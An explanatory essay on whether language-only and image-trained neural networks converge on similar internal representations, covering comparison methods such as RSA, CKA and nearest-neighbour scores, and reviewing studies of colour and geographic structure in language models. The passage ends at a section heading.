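# Whether text-only and vision-trained models converge on the same representations of the world

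## The question and how representations are compared

Language models are neural networks that learn by predicting text. Many have been trained only on text, with no images, sound or sensor readings. Such a model can still place orange between red and yellow, and the pattern appears in its internal representations as well as its answers. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared three such models' internal representations of common English colour words with CIELAB, a colour space whose distances track the differences that people perceive. The two arrangements matched, and the match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. In both CIELAB and BERT, a text-only model that Google released in 2018, the colours nearest to violet include purple, lavender and pink, and the farthest include olive and black.

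Models trained on images arrange things in similar ways to text-only models, and some researchers think that the two kinds of model grow more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of that idea. The idea bears on functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. A model with a camera and a model without one may end up with the same internal map of colours. Whether that would show that the camera adds nothing that matters depends a great deal on what the researchers measured.

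### Text-only, vision-trained and jointly trained models

A text-only model is a neural network trained on text and never on images, sound or other sensor data. A vision-trained model is one trained on images, but its training often involves words too. Some vision models learn from pictures alone, for instance by filling in hidden patches. Others learn to assign pictures labels from a fixed list of words that people chose. OpenAI's CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models match language models more closely than other vision models do, and that the match weakens after further training on labelled pictures. A match between a language model and CLIP is therefore weaker evidence about vision than a match with a model that learned only from pixels.

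Some models train on both text and images. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) distinguishes late fusion, where engineers train a model on text first and add images afterwards, from early fusion, where images are present from the first training step. In the early-fusion set-up that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, the system cuts each image into patches, turns each patch into a vector and places the vectors among the words of a document, all inside one network. Training scores the network only on the words it predicts, so the images influence it through the surrounding text. The field has been moving towards early fusion, according to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), which cites Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 as examples.

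Most leading models are unsuitable for this question because they have trained on images as well as text. If such a model arranges colours the way people do, nobody can tell whether it learned this from the text or the images. Clean tests use text-only models with open weights, meaning that the developer has published the network's parameters. Anyone can then run the network and read its internal vectors, whereas users of a closed model see only its replies. The models best suited to these tests are rarely the most capable of their day.

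Large models that may be text-only still appear. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model trained on more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), as text in, text out. This describes what the finished model accepts and produces, but not what its training data contained. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek released a version that handles images, built on the text model V4 Flash. A text-only model and a vision-trained one can therefore have nearly the same name, so a study has to state exactly which model it used.

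### From coordinates to similarity structure

For every input, each layer of a neural network produces a vector, which is a list of numbers, one per artificial neuron. This vector is usually called the input's representation or embedding. Modern models have thousands of neurons per layer, so nobody can picture the space containing these vectors, but distances and angles work the same way there as on paper. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of "dog", whose vector in a language model is fairly close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses".

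Comparing vectors across two models is harder, because a given position in the vector has no common meaning. One model's vector for "dog" might have 0.8 in position 12 and another's −0.3, even if the models represent dogs in the same way. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, and the weights that read from them in the same way, produces a network with exactly the same outputs but different coordinates. More generally, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that multiplying a layer's activity by any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by the inverse, leaves the output unchanged. The models may also use different numbers of dimensions, such as 1,000 in one and 4,000 in the other.

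Neuroscientists ran into the problem first. The measurement points in a brain scan have no natural pairing with the units of a computer model, or even with the points in another person's scan. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed comparing items within each system before comparing the systems. The method measures the distance between every pair of items in model A and records the results in a table, does the same for model B, and then compares the two tables, so the models' coordinates never have to be matched. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described it to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

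If $f(x_i)$ is the vector for item $i$, each entry in the table can be the inner product of two items' vectors, $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The pattern in the table is the model's similarity structure. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems share a similarity structure. The term is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

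Models can be compared even when they take different kinds of input, as long as the inputs come in pairs. Huh and colleagues took captioned pictures from Wikipedia, fed the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and built one table from each. Each row in the vision table corresponds to a picture, and the same row in the language table corresponds to its caption. This makes it possible to check whether pictures that lie close together in the vision model have captions that lie close together in the language model.

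### Linear probes and control tasks

Researchers can apply a linear probe to a single model. They pick a known property, such as the latitude of a city or the lightness of a colour, and fit a linear formula that predicts it from the model's vectors. If the formula also works on items not used in the fitting, the vectors encode the property in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

A probe may learn a task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) warn in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a representation has lost no information about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, including tasks the model itself cannot do. To test for this, they use a control task, which assigns each word a random answer that stays the same each time the word appears. The researcher trains the same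 kind of probe to produce these answers. Nothing about English predicts them, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested this on part-of-speech tagging (deciding whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) with ELMo, a text-only model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A larger probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes had nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but much of the larger probe's score could have come from memorization. The correction can also reverse a ranking. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4).

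Selectivity is a less precise measure than it seems, though the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as the standard baseline for probes. It relies on the assumption that a probe's success on random answers comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by replacing the trained language model with a randomly initialised one. Accuracy on the random answers dropped substantially, which shouldn't happen if the vectors made no difference. High selectivity is still reassuring, but it isn't a pure measure of what the representation contains.

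A probe also leaves out most of the geometry. It uses only the combination of directions that predicts the property, so it can succeed equally well on many different arrangements of the same items. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe an example from brain scanning. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the activity patterns for each colour cluster together well enough to identify which colour a person is looking at. The arrangement of those clusters doesn't follow perceptual colour space, although it does in V4, a later area.

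### Four scores for a whole arrangement

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, is the most direct use of the two tables. It measures the dissimilarity of every pair of items in each system, then correlates the two lists. *The topology of representational geometry* traces the idea to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who called it "second order isomorphism". Most studies use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs from most alike to least alike. Stretching all the large distances in a model therefore doesn't change the score, as long as the pairs stay in the same order.

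Abdou and colleagues applied RSA and a linear probe to the same models, with a control task in which each colour sample was given another sample's CIELAB coordinates. When BERT was given the colour words in a fixed set of simple sentences, the probe's best selectivity (here the share of variance explained, minus the control's share) was 0.76. The best RSA result was 0.24, a rank correlation over the 153 possible pairs of 18 colour words. These numbers are on different scales and don't contradict each other. The probe could pick out the directions that carry colour, while RSA compared whole vectors, including everything else that BERT encodes about the words.

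Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, works on inner products. Put one item's vector in each row of a matrix $X$ for the first model and $Y$ for the second, and subtract each column's average. The linear version is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) offers a friendlier reading: treat each model's centred table of inner products as one very long vector, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a model's whole space, or enlarging it evenly, leaves the score alone. Stretching some directions more than others changes it.

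Kornblith and colleagues, who brought CKA into the study of neural networks, wanted that combination. Although an invertible linear map needn't affect what a network does, they proved that a score unchanged by all such maps has a serious flaw. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test items, the score is the same for every representation whose item vectors are linearly independent. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points share the directions along which their representations vary most, so a score should reflect how much variation each direction has. The directions with the most variation dominate CKA, however, so two models can score well while differing in fine detail.

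Researchers can also fit one model's vectors directly onto the other's, without using the tables. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis rotates and, if necessary, mirrors the vectors of model B until they lie as close as possible to those of model A, then measures the mismatch by the remaining distance. This measure ignores the orientation of each set of vectors but still depends on the actual distances within it. The version used in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) requires both models' vectors to have the same number of dimensions, so for most pairs of models a researcher has to trim or pad one set first. Unlike RSA and CKA, the method gives an explicit map from one space to the other.

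The mutual nearest-neighbour score keeps the least information. For each item, one lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in model A and its $k$ nearest in model B, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by $k$. The score is the average over all items. The set searched for neighbours is called the gallery. The score doesn't depend on the order within a list, the distances, or anything beyond the $k$-th neighbour. Huh and colleagues preferred it to CKA partly because they doubted that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, matters much. They also show that CKA reduces to the neighbour score, up to a constant, if one keeps only the pairs of items that are neighbours in both models and counts each pair as one.

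### A worked example with five colours

Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but a straight line is enough to see how the neighbour score behaves. Suppose a text-only model A puts five colour words at these points: red 0, orange 2, yellow 5, green 9, blue 15. A vision-trained model B puts pictures of the same colours at blue 0, red 4, orange 6, yellow 9, green 13. The spacing from red through to green is identical in the two. Only blue has moved, to the other side of red, as if someone had cut the colour wheel open at a different place. With $k=2$ the neighbour lists are:

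| Item | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared | Shared ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | orange, yellow | orange, blue | 1 | 0.5 |
| orange | red, yellow | red, yellow | 2 | 1 |
| yellow | orange, green | orange, green | 2 | 1 |
| green | yellow, blue | yellow, orange | 1 | 0.5 |
| blue | green, yellow | red, orange | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3, and 3 divided by 5 items gives a score of 0.6.

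Our score of 0.6 is barely better than the 0.5 expected from two unrelated models. Each item has four possible neighbours, and B lists two of them. If B's list has nothing to do with A's, each of A's two neighbours has a 2 in 4 chance of being on it, so the expected overlap is one neighbour out of two. Gröger and colleagues prove that the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for a gallery of $n$ items. The length of the vectors doesn't affect it. A neighbour score therefore means very little without $k$ and the size of the gallery. In the tests that Gröger and colleagues ran, with 1,024 picture–caption pairs and $k=10$, chance is 10/1,023, just under 0.01, so a score of 0.1 would be about ten times what unrelated models get.

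Suppose a third model, C, has red at 0, orange at 1, yellow at 21, green at 41 and blue at 42. Every colour has the same two nearest neighbours in C as in A, so the score between them is 1. But A spreads the colours along the line with gradually growing gaps (2, 3, 4, 6), while C has two tight pairs with yellow halfway between them (1, 20, 20, 1). The distance between green and blue is three times the distance between red and orange in A, but the two distances are equal in C, so no rotation or change of scale will turn one arrangement into the other. RSA with Spearman's rank correlation gives about 0.83, which reflects part of the difference.

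Gröger and colleagues report that real language and vision models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours without agreeing on the distances between them.

### Functional roles and three separate claims

A state's functional role is what typically causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what it causes in turn. For example, damage to the body typically causes pain, and pain combines with the belief that the stove is hot to make a person pull their hand away. According to functionalism, anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. In a text-only model, strings of words typically cause the state for "orange", and that state typically affects which word comes next. In a vision-trained model, the causes are pixels. Functionalists disagree about whether a functional role includes only inputs and outputs like these or also the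 oranges themselves.

Discussions of the evidence tend to run together three claims that need separate support:

- Text-only models contain structure that resembles the structure of the world.
- Text-only models and vision-trained models share that structure.
- Because they share it, sensing has no functional role of its own.

A probe that reads latitude from a text-only model is evidence that the model has world-like structure, but not that it shares this structure with a vision model. A language model might represent cities by where they lie on the map, while a vision model represents them by what their streets look like. Both would reflect the world accurately, yet a city's nearest neighbours in one model might be almost entirely different from its neighbours in the other. Models can also share representations that reflect little of the world. Two models trained on the same data may agree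 because both have absorbed its quirks, so agreement carries more weight when the models were trained on different kinds of data. Even then, the choice of test items matters. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions used in the best-known comparison contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what people come across in the world is hard to put into words.

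The claim about sensing differs because it concerns causes and effects. RSA, CKA, the rotation and the neighbour score compare finished vectors without taking into account what produced them or what effects they have. For example, a printed tide table and a tide gauge in the harbour might agree to within a few centimetres over a calm year. All four scores would then be close to their maximum, even though only the gauge responds when a storm raises the sea.

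A functionalist can accept all of this and still deny that it matters, because cameras and text are both ways of getting signals into a system, and the mental part is what happens to the signals afterwards. That view may be right, but it is a claim about which causes belong to a mental state's role, and it would need defending even if two models had an alignment score of 1.

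## Colour in models trained only on text

Colour is convenient for testing text-only models because psychologists have spent decades measuring how similar colours look to people, and most of their findings fit into a three-dimensional space. Researchers can compare a model's arrangement of colours with that space or with people's similarity ratings.

### CIELAB

People notice small changes much more readily in some parts of the colour range than in others. In 1942 MacAdam showed that the smallest noticeable differences around a colour form an ellipse, and that the ellipse's size and direction vary from one colour to the next. Physical measurements of light are therefore a poor guide to how different two colours look. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced CIELAB in 1976 to correct for this. It gives every colour three coordinates: lightness ($L^*$), a position between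 green and red ($a^*$), and a position between blue and yellow ($b^*$). The perceived difference between two colours is then roughly the straight-line distance between them:

$$\Delta E=\sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2+(\Delta a^*)^2+(\Delta b^*)^2}$$

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) states that people can just notice a colour distance of about 2.3 under controlled conditions.

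*Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) explains that CIELAB distances still mispredict which colours people can tell apart in parts of the space, and that the CIE now uses a more complicated formula called CIEDE2000. That formula is designed for small differences, such as those between two batches of paint. Whether red looks more like blue or green is a different kind of judgement, and CIELAB is a less reliable guide to it.

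### Eighteen colour words in three language models

Abdou and colleagues took their human data from a survey in which 51 American English speakers named each of 330 Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples. The speakers used 122 different words, and for RSA the researchers kept the 18 most common, including red, green, peach, maroon and aqua. They gave each word a position in CIELAB by averaging the coordinates of the chips that people had given that name.

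The three language models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. A word's vector in these models depends on the sentence around it, so the researchers extracted vectors for each colour word alone, in random sentences from the web, and in 366 fixed sentences about objects that come in many colours, such as fans and skirts.

The correlations with CIELAB were modest. In the fixed sentences, ELECTRA's best layer reached 0.23, close to BERT's 0.24. RoBERTa had the highest score, 0.33, with words entered alone. The measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how the model and CIELAB rank pairs of colours by similarity. A correlation of 0.24 means that for any two pairs, such as red–orange and red–blue, they rank the two pairs in the same order about 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. These scores come from the best of many layers. BERT's average across layers in the fixed sentences was 0.19,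 and with words entered alone the averages for BERT and ELECTRA were close to zero. The match was still better than chance, since shuffling the colours removed it.

Much simpler methods found some of the same structure. One baseline represented each colour word only by how often other words appeared within one, two or three words of it, compared with chance. Its correlations were 0.14, 0.11 and 0.17 respectively, and only the last was significant. Another baseline, fastText, gives each word the same vector in every sentence, and it scored 0.23, almost the same as BERT. Within the BERT family, the best correlation rose unevenly with size, from 0.08 for a version with four layers to 0.24 for the largest.

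The researchers also found that words for warm colours matched better than words for cool ones. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, and words that describe a wide variety of things matched better. Words that appeared more often in sentences like "the banana is yellow" didn't match any better, even though such sentences might seem the closest thing in text to pointing at a colour. In a preliminary check, two models trained on both text and visual data gave much the same results as the text-only ones.

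### Why the probe scored so much higher

The linear probe's selectivity reached about 0.75 partly because the probe can ignore information unrelated to colour. The larger reason is how the researchers built the probe's input, which makes the high score less impressive.

The probe predicted the colours of chips, but a language model has no vector for a chip. Abdou and colleagues built one by averaging the vectors of the words people had used to name that chip, weighted by how many people used each word. If 40 people called a chip green and 11 called it blue, its vector lay nearly four-fifths of the way from "blue" to "green". The probe's input therefore already contained the judgements of 51 sighted people.

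With only 18 words and vectors of about a thousand numbers, a linear formula can assign any colour to each word and then place every chip at the weighted average of those colours. It could do this even with random word vectors, as long as each word had a different one. The control task doesn't rule this out, because swapping the chips' colours breaks the link between the colours and people's names for them, so the control score would be low whatever the word vectors contained. A better control would keep the chips' colours and replace the word vectors with random ones.

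The scores fit this explanation. Selectivity was 0.70 to 0.72 for the simple co-occurrence counts, 0.72 for fastText, 0.73 for the smallest BERT, 0.76 for the largest and 0.78 for ELECTRA. Most of the 0.75 probably comes from the naming survey, and the language models add a few hundredths. RSA is better evidence because the model's side of the comparison uses no human judgements. It supports the limited conclusion that the arrangement of the vectors for common colour words is weakly but reliably related to how the colours look.

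### Fanciful colour names

Almost all the words in that study were ordinary colour names. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023) tested harder ones. They collected 953,522 English names from a website where anyone can name a colour, including "mysterious skyscape" and "mathematically perfect purple", and scored each for how concrete and how subjective it was. They then compared CIELAB-style colour coordinates with vectors from the text-trained models BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The match was low overall and fell further as the names became more subjective. FastText again performed competitively.

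The same models did well on a second task, filling in the missing word in a comparison between two colour names, such as "darker" in "rotten meat red is darker than ripe red pepper". After about ten examples, the models usually ranked the right word at or near the top of 81 options, even for subjective names. This suggests that they had some knowledge of how the colours compare that a linear map to colour coordinates didn't recover. However, a model could do fairly well by always favouring common answers like "darker" and "lighter", which weakens this evidence.

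### Asking models to rate colours

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were. The best correlations with human ratings were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.89 for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The pitch result is the most impressive because the researchers had recently collected those ratings themselves, so the models were unlikely to have trained on them. The colour ratings covered 14 colours and dated from 1954. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples.

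GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but the images don't seem to explain its success in that study. Its correlation was higher than the older models' average by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for pitch, where images don't help.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, set a stricter test. An ordinary correlation takes for granted that red in one system corresponds to red in the other. It can be high when two systems agree only on broad groups, such as greens versus pinks. Kawakita and colleagues removed the labels and asked whether the distances alone were enough to work out which colour was which. If $D_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity of colours $i$ and $j$ according to people, and $D'_{kl}$ is the dissimilarity of colours $k$ and $l$ according to the model, their method looks for the pairing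 $\Gamma$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

where $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight with which the method pairs the people's colour $i$ with the model's colour $k$. The sum is small when colours that are far apart for people are paired with colours that are equally far apart for the model. The researchers used the labels only at the end, to count how many of the 93 colours the method had paired correctly. A perfectly regular colour wheel would fail this test, since every rotation of it would fit equally well. Success depends on irregularities that both systems share.

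The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision. The table shows how closely each alternative matched them.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours paired correctly without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB, using CIEDE2000 | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

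Chance accuracy is 1 in 93, or about 1.1%. GPT-4's result is remarkable but weak evidence about what models can learn from text alone, because GPT-4 had also trained on images. GPT-3.5, which hadn't, did far worse. The two models also differ in size and training text, so the gap can't be attributed to images alone.

CIELAB, the standard map of human colour perception, did little better than chance at matching people's similarity ratings. A model's colour similarities could therefore differ from CIELAB's and still match people's ratings.

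Both studies described the colours by hex codes, which complicates the results. A hex code such as #9B081A specifies the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour, so it is a measurement written as text, and language models can decode it. When Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave that code to open-weight models, one continuation was "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which is almost exactly right. A model that receives such a code isn't relying only on what people have written about colours. But decoding alone wouldn't produce GPT-4's result, because the red, green and blue values by themselves matched people's judgements so poorly. GPT-4 must have learned something about how those values relate to human judgement.

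Singh and Chopra examined the models' internal vectors as well as their answers. When the input was hex codes, the vectors for different colours formed a ring resembling the human colour wheel. The ring was weak in the first layers, clearest in the early-middle ones and fainter towards the end. Singh and Chopra warn that a matching arrangement is evidence of similar organisation, not of human-like perception.

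### Six models and ten languages

Loyola and colleagues returned to the subject in October 2026 with newer models and colours described in words instead of codes. Five of the models were trained only on text: two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The sixth, PaliGemma2, was also trained on images. One dataset held 8,521 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green" and its equivalents in Korean or Polish. Another held 21,364 fanciful names in six languages. At every layer, the researchers averaged the vectors of the words in each description and compared the averages with CIELAB, using a version of CKA in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance.

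The match was weak. On the plain English descriptions, it peaked at around 0.2 in the first few layers and had typically dropped by about 80% by the last layer. Scores were higher for a set of 122 Munsell chips, but much of that advantage came from the smaller sample. When the researchers cut the English descriptions to 122, the peaks rose to between 0.20 and 0.26, and the scores still fell with depth.

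Loyola and colleagues describe the peak as lying in the early to intermediate layers. But in their tables, the peak for Llama, Mistral and Qwen is at layer 0, which holds the fixed vectors that the network looks up before it combines any words. In those models, these vectors therefore match CIELAB best, and further processing weakens the match. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the ring that Singh and Chopra found deeper in their models, because the pieces of a hex code mean little until the network combines them, whereas the word "green" is informative from the start.

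Basic colour words accounted for much of the match. The peak score was between 0.31 and 0.41 for descriptions containing one, such as "bright red", and between 0.07 and 0.10 for those without one, such as "dull teal". Shared vocabulary probably explains some of this. "Dark green" and "light green" have a word in common, so their averaged vectors will be close at layer 0 even if the model has no information about what green looks like.

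The arrangements of colours in different languages matched each other much more closely than any of them matched CIELAB. The researchers compared how the same set of colours was arranged when described in each of two languages. In the text-only models, the average CKA score was 0.60 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. The contrast with the score of 0.2 for CIELAB is probably somewhat exaggerated, because both languages' vectors come from the same network and share its quirks, and because CKA tends to run higher on small samples, which the comparisons between languages often had to use.

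PaliGemma2, which was trained on images as well as text, differed only slightly from the text-only models. Its agreement between languages was 0.56 at layer 0, lower than in any text-only model, but still 0.54 halfway through and 0.34 at the end. At the same points, agreement in Gemma-2-2B, a text-only model with the same number of layers, was 0.60, 0.44 and 0.30. With only one image-trained model, nobody can tell whether the images caused the difference, and Loyola and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

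They also trained linear probes on practical colour tasks. A probe on Mistral's layer 6 vectors sorted colours into warm and cool with 96.7% accuracy. The researchers argue that probe accuracy rises and falls across layers with how closely the vectors match CIELAB, and in one case the correlation was 0.70. However, only 12.5% of 120 correlations between geometric measures and task accuracy were significant, so the link is looser than that figure suggests. Sorting colours into warm and cool also requires little more than knowing which colour words belong in each group.

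Their conclusion is that the models learn "universal color-language geometry, not universal color-perception geometry".

### Models trained on images

Vision-trained models have had mixed results in matching human colour perception, so never having seen colours may not fully explain where text-only models fall short. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues, 2023) reported differences between the networks and people. According to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi more recently compared 16 networks with human similarity ratings of 93 colours and found that only CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures, agreed with people in fine detail. Training on images was evidently not enough for the other networks, and captions may have supplied part of what was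 missing.

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, used a different reference and got a different ranking. Their reference was a model of colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people, in which a shade can belong partly to "red" and partly to "dark red". Of the eleven vision-trained models they tested, two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures without labels or captions, matched it most closely. Their correlation with it was about 0.67, against 0.58 for the next best model. They still led after the researchers corrected for CIELAB distance.

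Igali and Shamoi suggest that a network trained to rebuild pixels has to preserve colour, while one trained to match captions can discard shades that captions seldom mention. Their reference was a naming scheme that computes each category directly from hue, saturation and brightness, which may also have favoured a network that keeps pixel values intact. Even so, a model can match the way people divide up colours without learning from words.

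Ehab and colleagues tested finer distinctions, using 18 reference colours. They sampled 500 shades near each one, half of them inside the region that people can't distinguish from the reference. They then checked whether the 250 shades closest to the reference in a vision model were the same 250. Across more than 50 models, the best overlap (shared shades divided by all the shades in either set) was about 0.22, and they conclude that human-like thresholds don't emerge from current training. However, picking 250 of the 500 shades at random would give an overlap of about 0.33, so by this description every model did worse than chance, and the result is weak evidence until someone explains why.

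In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on 360 photographs of rocks. Most models captured lightness and grain size well but captured the contrast between red and green poorly. On that dimension, the correlation with human ratings was 0.01 for ResNet-50, an image classifier, and 0.09 for a CLIP model. Models that combine vision with a full language model did better, from 0.32 for GPT-4o to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.80 when the researchers allowed its map ten dimensions instead of eight, so the information was present but spread across more dimensions.

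In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of language model also affects how models that combine vision and language name colours, independently of the visual part. One of these models, Molmo, agreed with people on 98% of typical, strongly coloured chips, but it agreed with two standard models of human naming on only 82% to 83% of the full set of 330 chips.

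### Colour perception or colour language

These results could mean that text contains enough information for a model to recover how colours look. They could also mean that a model recovers how people talk about colours, which resembles perception only because people talk about what they see. The two explanations lead to different predictions about shades that share a name. A model that had recovered how colours look should be able to arrange twenty greens the way people do, while one that had recovered only how people talk about them might place green correctly among the colours but capture little about the differences within it.

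When text-only models are given words, most of the evidence favours colour language as the source of their match to CIELAB. The match is several times stronger when a description contains a basic colour word, and it falls as names become more subjective. Fixed word vectors do nearly as well as full language models. Language affects the results even when the input is a number. Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the same hex codes in English and in Russian, which has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). In Russian, the model divided the blues between the two words, much as Russian speakers do.

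But the two readings differ less than they seem to. When most of 51 people call a chip orange, they are reporting something about how it looks. A model that learns how colour words relate to each other therefore learns roughly how the colours themselves look relative to one another, as people blind from birth also seem to do through conversation. The weak match to CIELAB also matters less than it first appears, because CIELAB itself matched people's similarity ratings poorly.

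It remains unproven that models trained only on text represent colour in fine detail. The best result, 91.4%, came from GPT-4, which had trained on images and received each colour as a set of measurements. GPT-3.5 received the same measurements but had not trained on images, and the method paired only 11 of its 93 colours correctly.

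## Maps and spatial relations in models trained only on text

A model's representations of cities are in one respect easier to check than its representations of colours, because every city has a latitude and a longitude, while no standard colour space quite fits people's judgements of how similar two colours look. Text also contains a lot of geographic information, because people tend to mention nearby places together.

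### Geography in word statistics

Researchers could draw rough maps from text long before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) used articles from three American newspapers to represent each of 50 large US cities as a list of 300 numbers summarising the contexts in which its name appeared. They then compared every pair of cities and used a standard algorithm to place similar ones close together on a flat surface. The correlation between this arrangement and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which might have produced these correlations, so Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often the city names appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlation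 was 0.32.

The method gives only relative positions and doesn't distinguish north from south or east from west. Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a blank sheet. The students' marks had correlations of 0.81 with true longitude and 0.83 with true latitude, clearly better than the best newspaper results of 0.61 and 0.44. Louwerse and Zwaan nevertheless describe the text-based estimates as similar to the students'.

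Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that how often city names occur together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted where those cities lie on the map of Middle-earth. People who had read Tolkien's text placed the cities in very similar positions to people who had memorised the map.

Middle-earth is fictional, so the spatial structure in the books must have come from Tolkien's own idea of where everything was. This is good evidence that text can encode a map. But because the procedure works for Gondor as well as Tennessee, recovering a map from text doesn't show that the text, or a model trained on it, has any connection to a real place.

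### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map inside Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, including lakes, colleges and railway stations as well as towns. They fed each name to the model, usually with nothing else, and recorded the vector at the end of the name in every layer. Then they fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

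$$\lVert Y-AW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Each row of $A$ is one place's vector, and the same row of $Y$ holds that place's latitude and longitude. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Without the penalty, a formula with thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in the sample.

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explained for places it hadn't been fitted on.

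| Llama-2 model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Accuracy rose with model size, most of all for places in New York, many of which are obscure. It also rose steadily through the first half of each network's layers and then levelled off. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, helped little, raising the largest model's world score from 0.911 to 0.926. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving its name made hardly any difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered the score. Pythia, another family of text-only models, did much worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this was because it was trained on about a seventh as much text.

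An $R^2$ near 0.9 still allows large errors on a map of the whole world. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the experiment with the smallest Llama-2 model and got almost the same $R^2$. For the places it could compare across methods, the median error was about 760 km, roughly the distance from London to Geneva.

### A map or a list of countries

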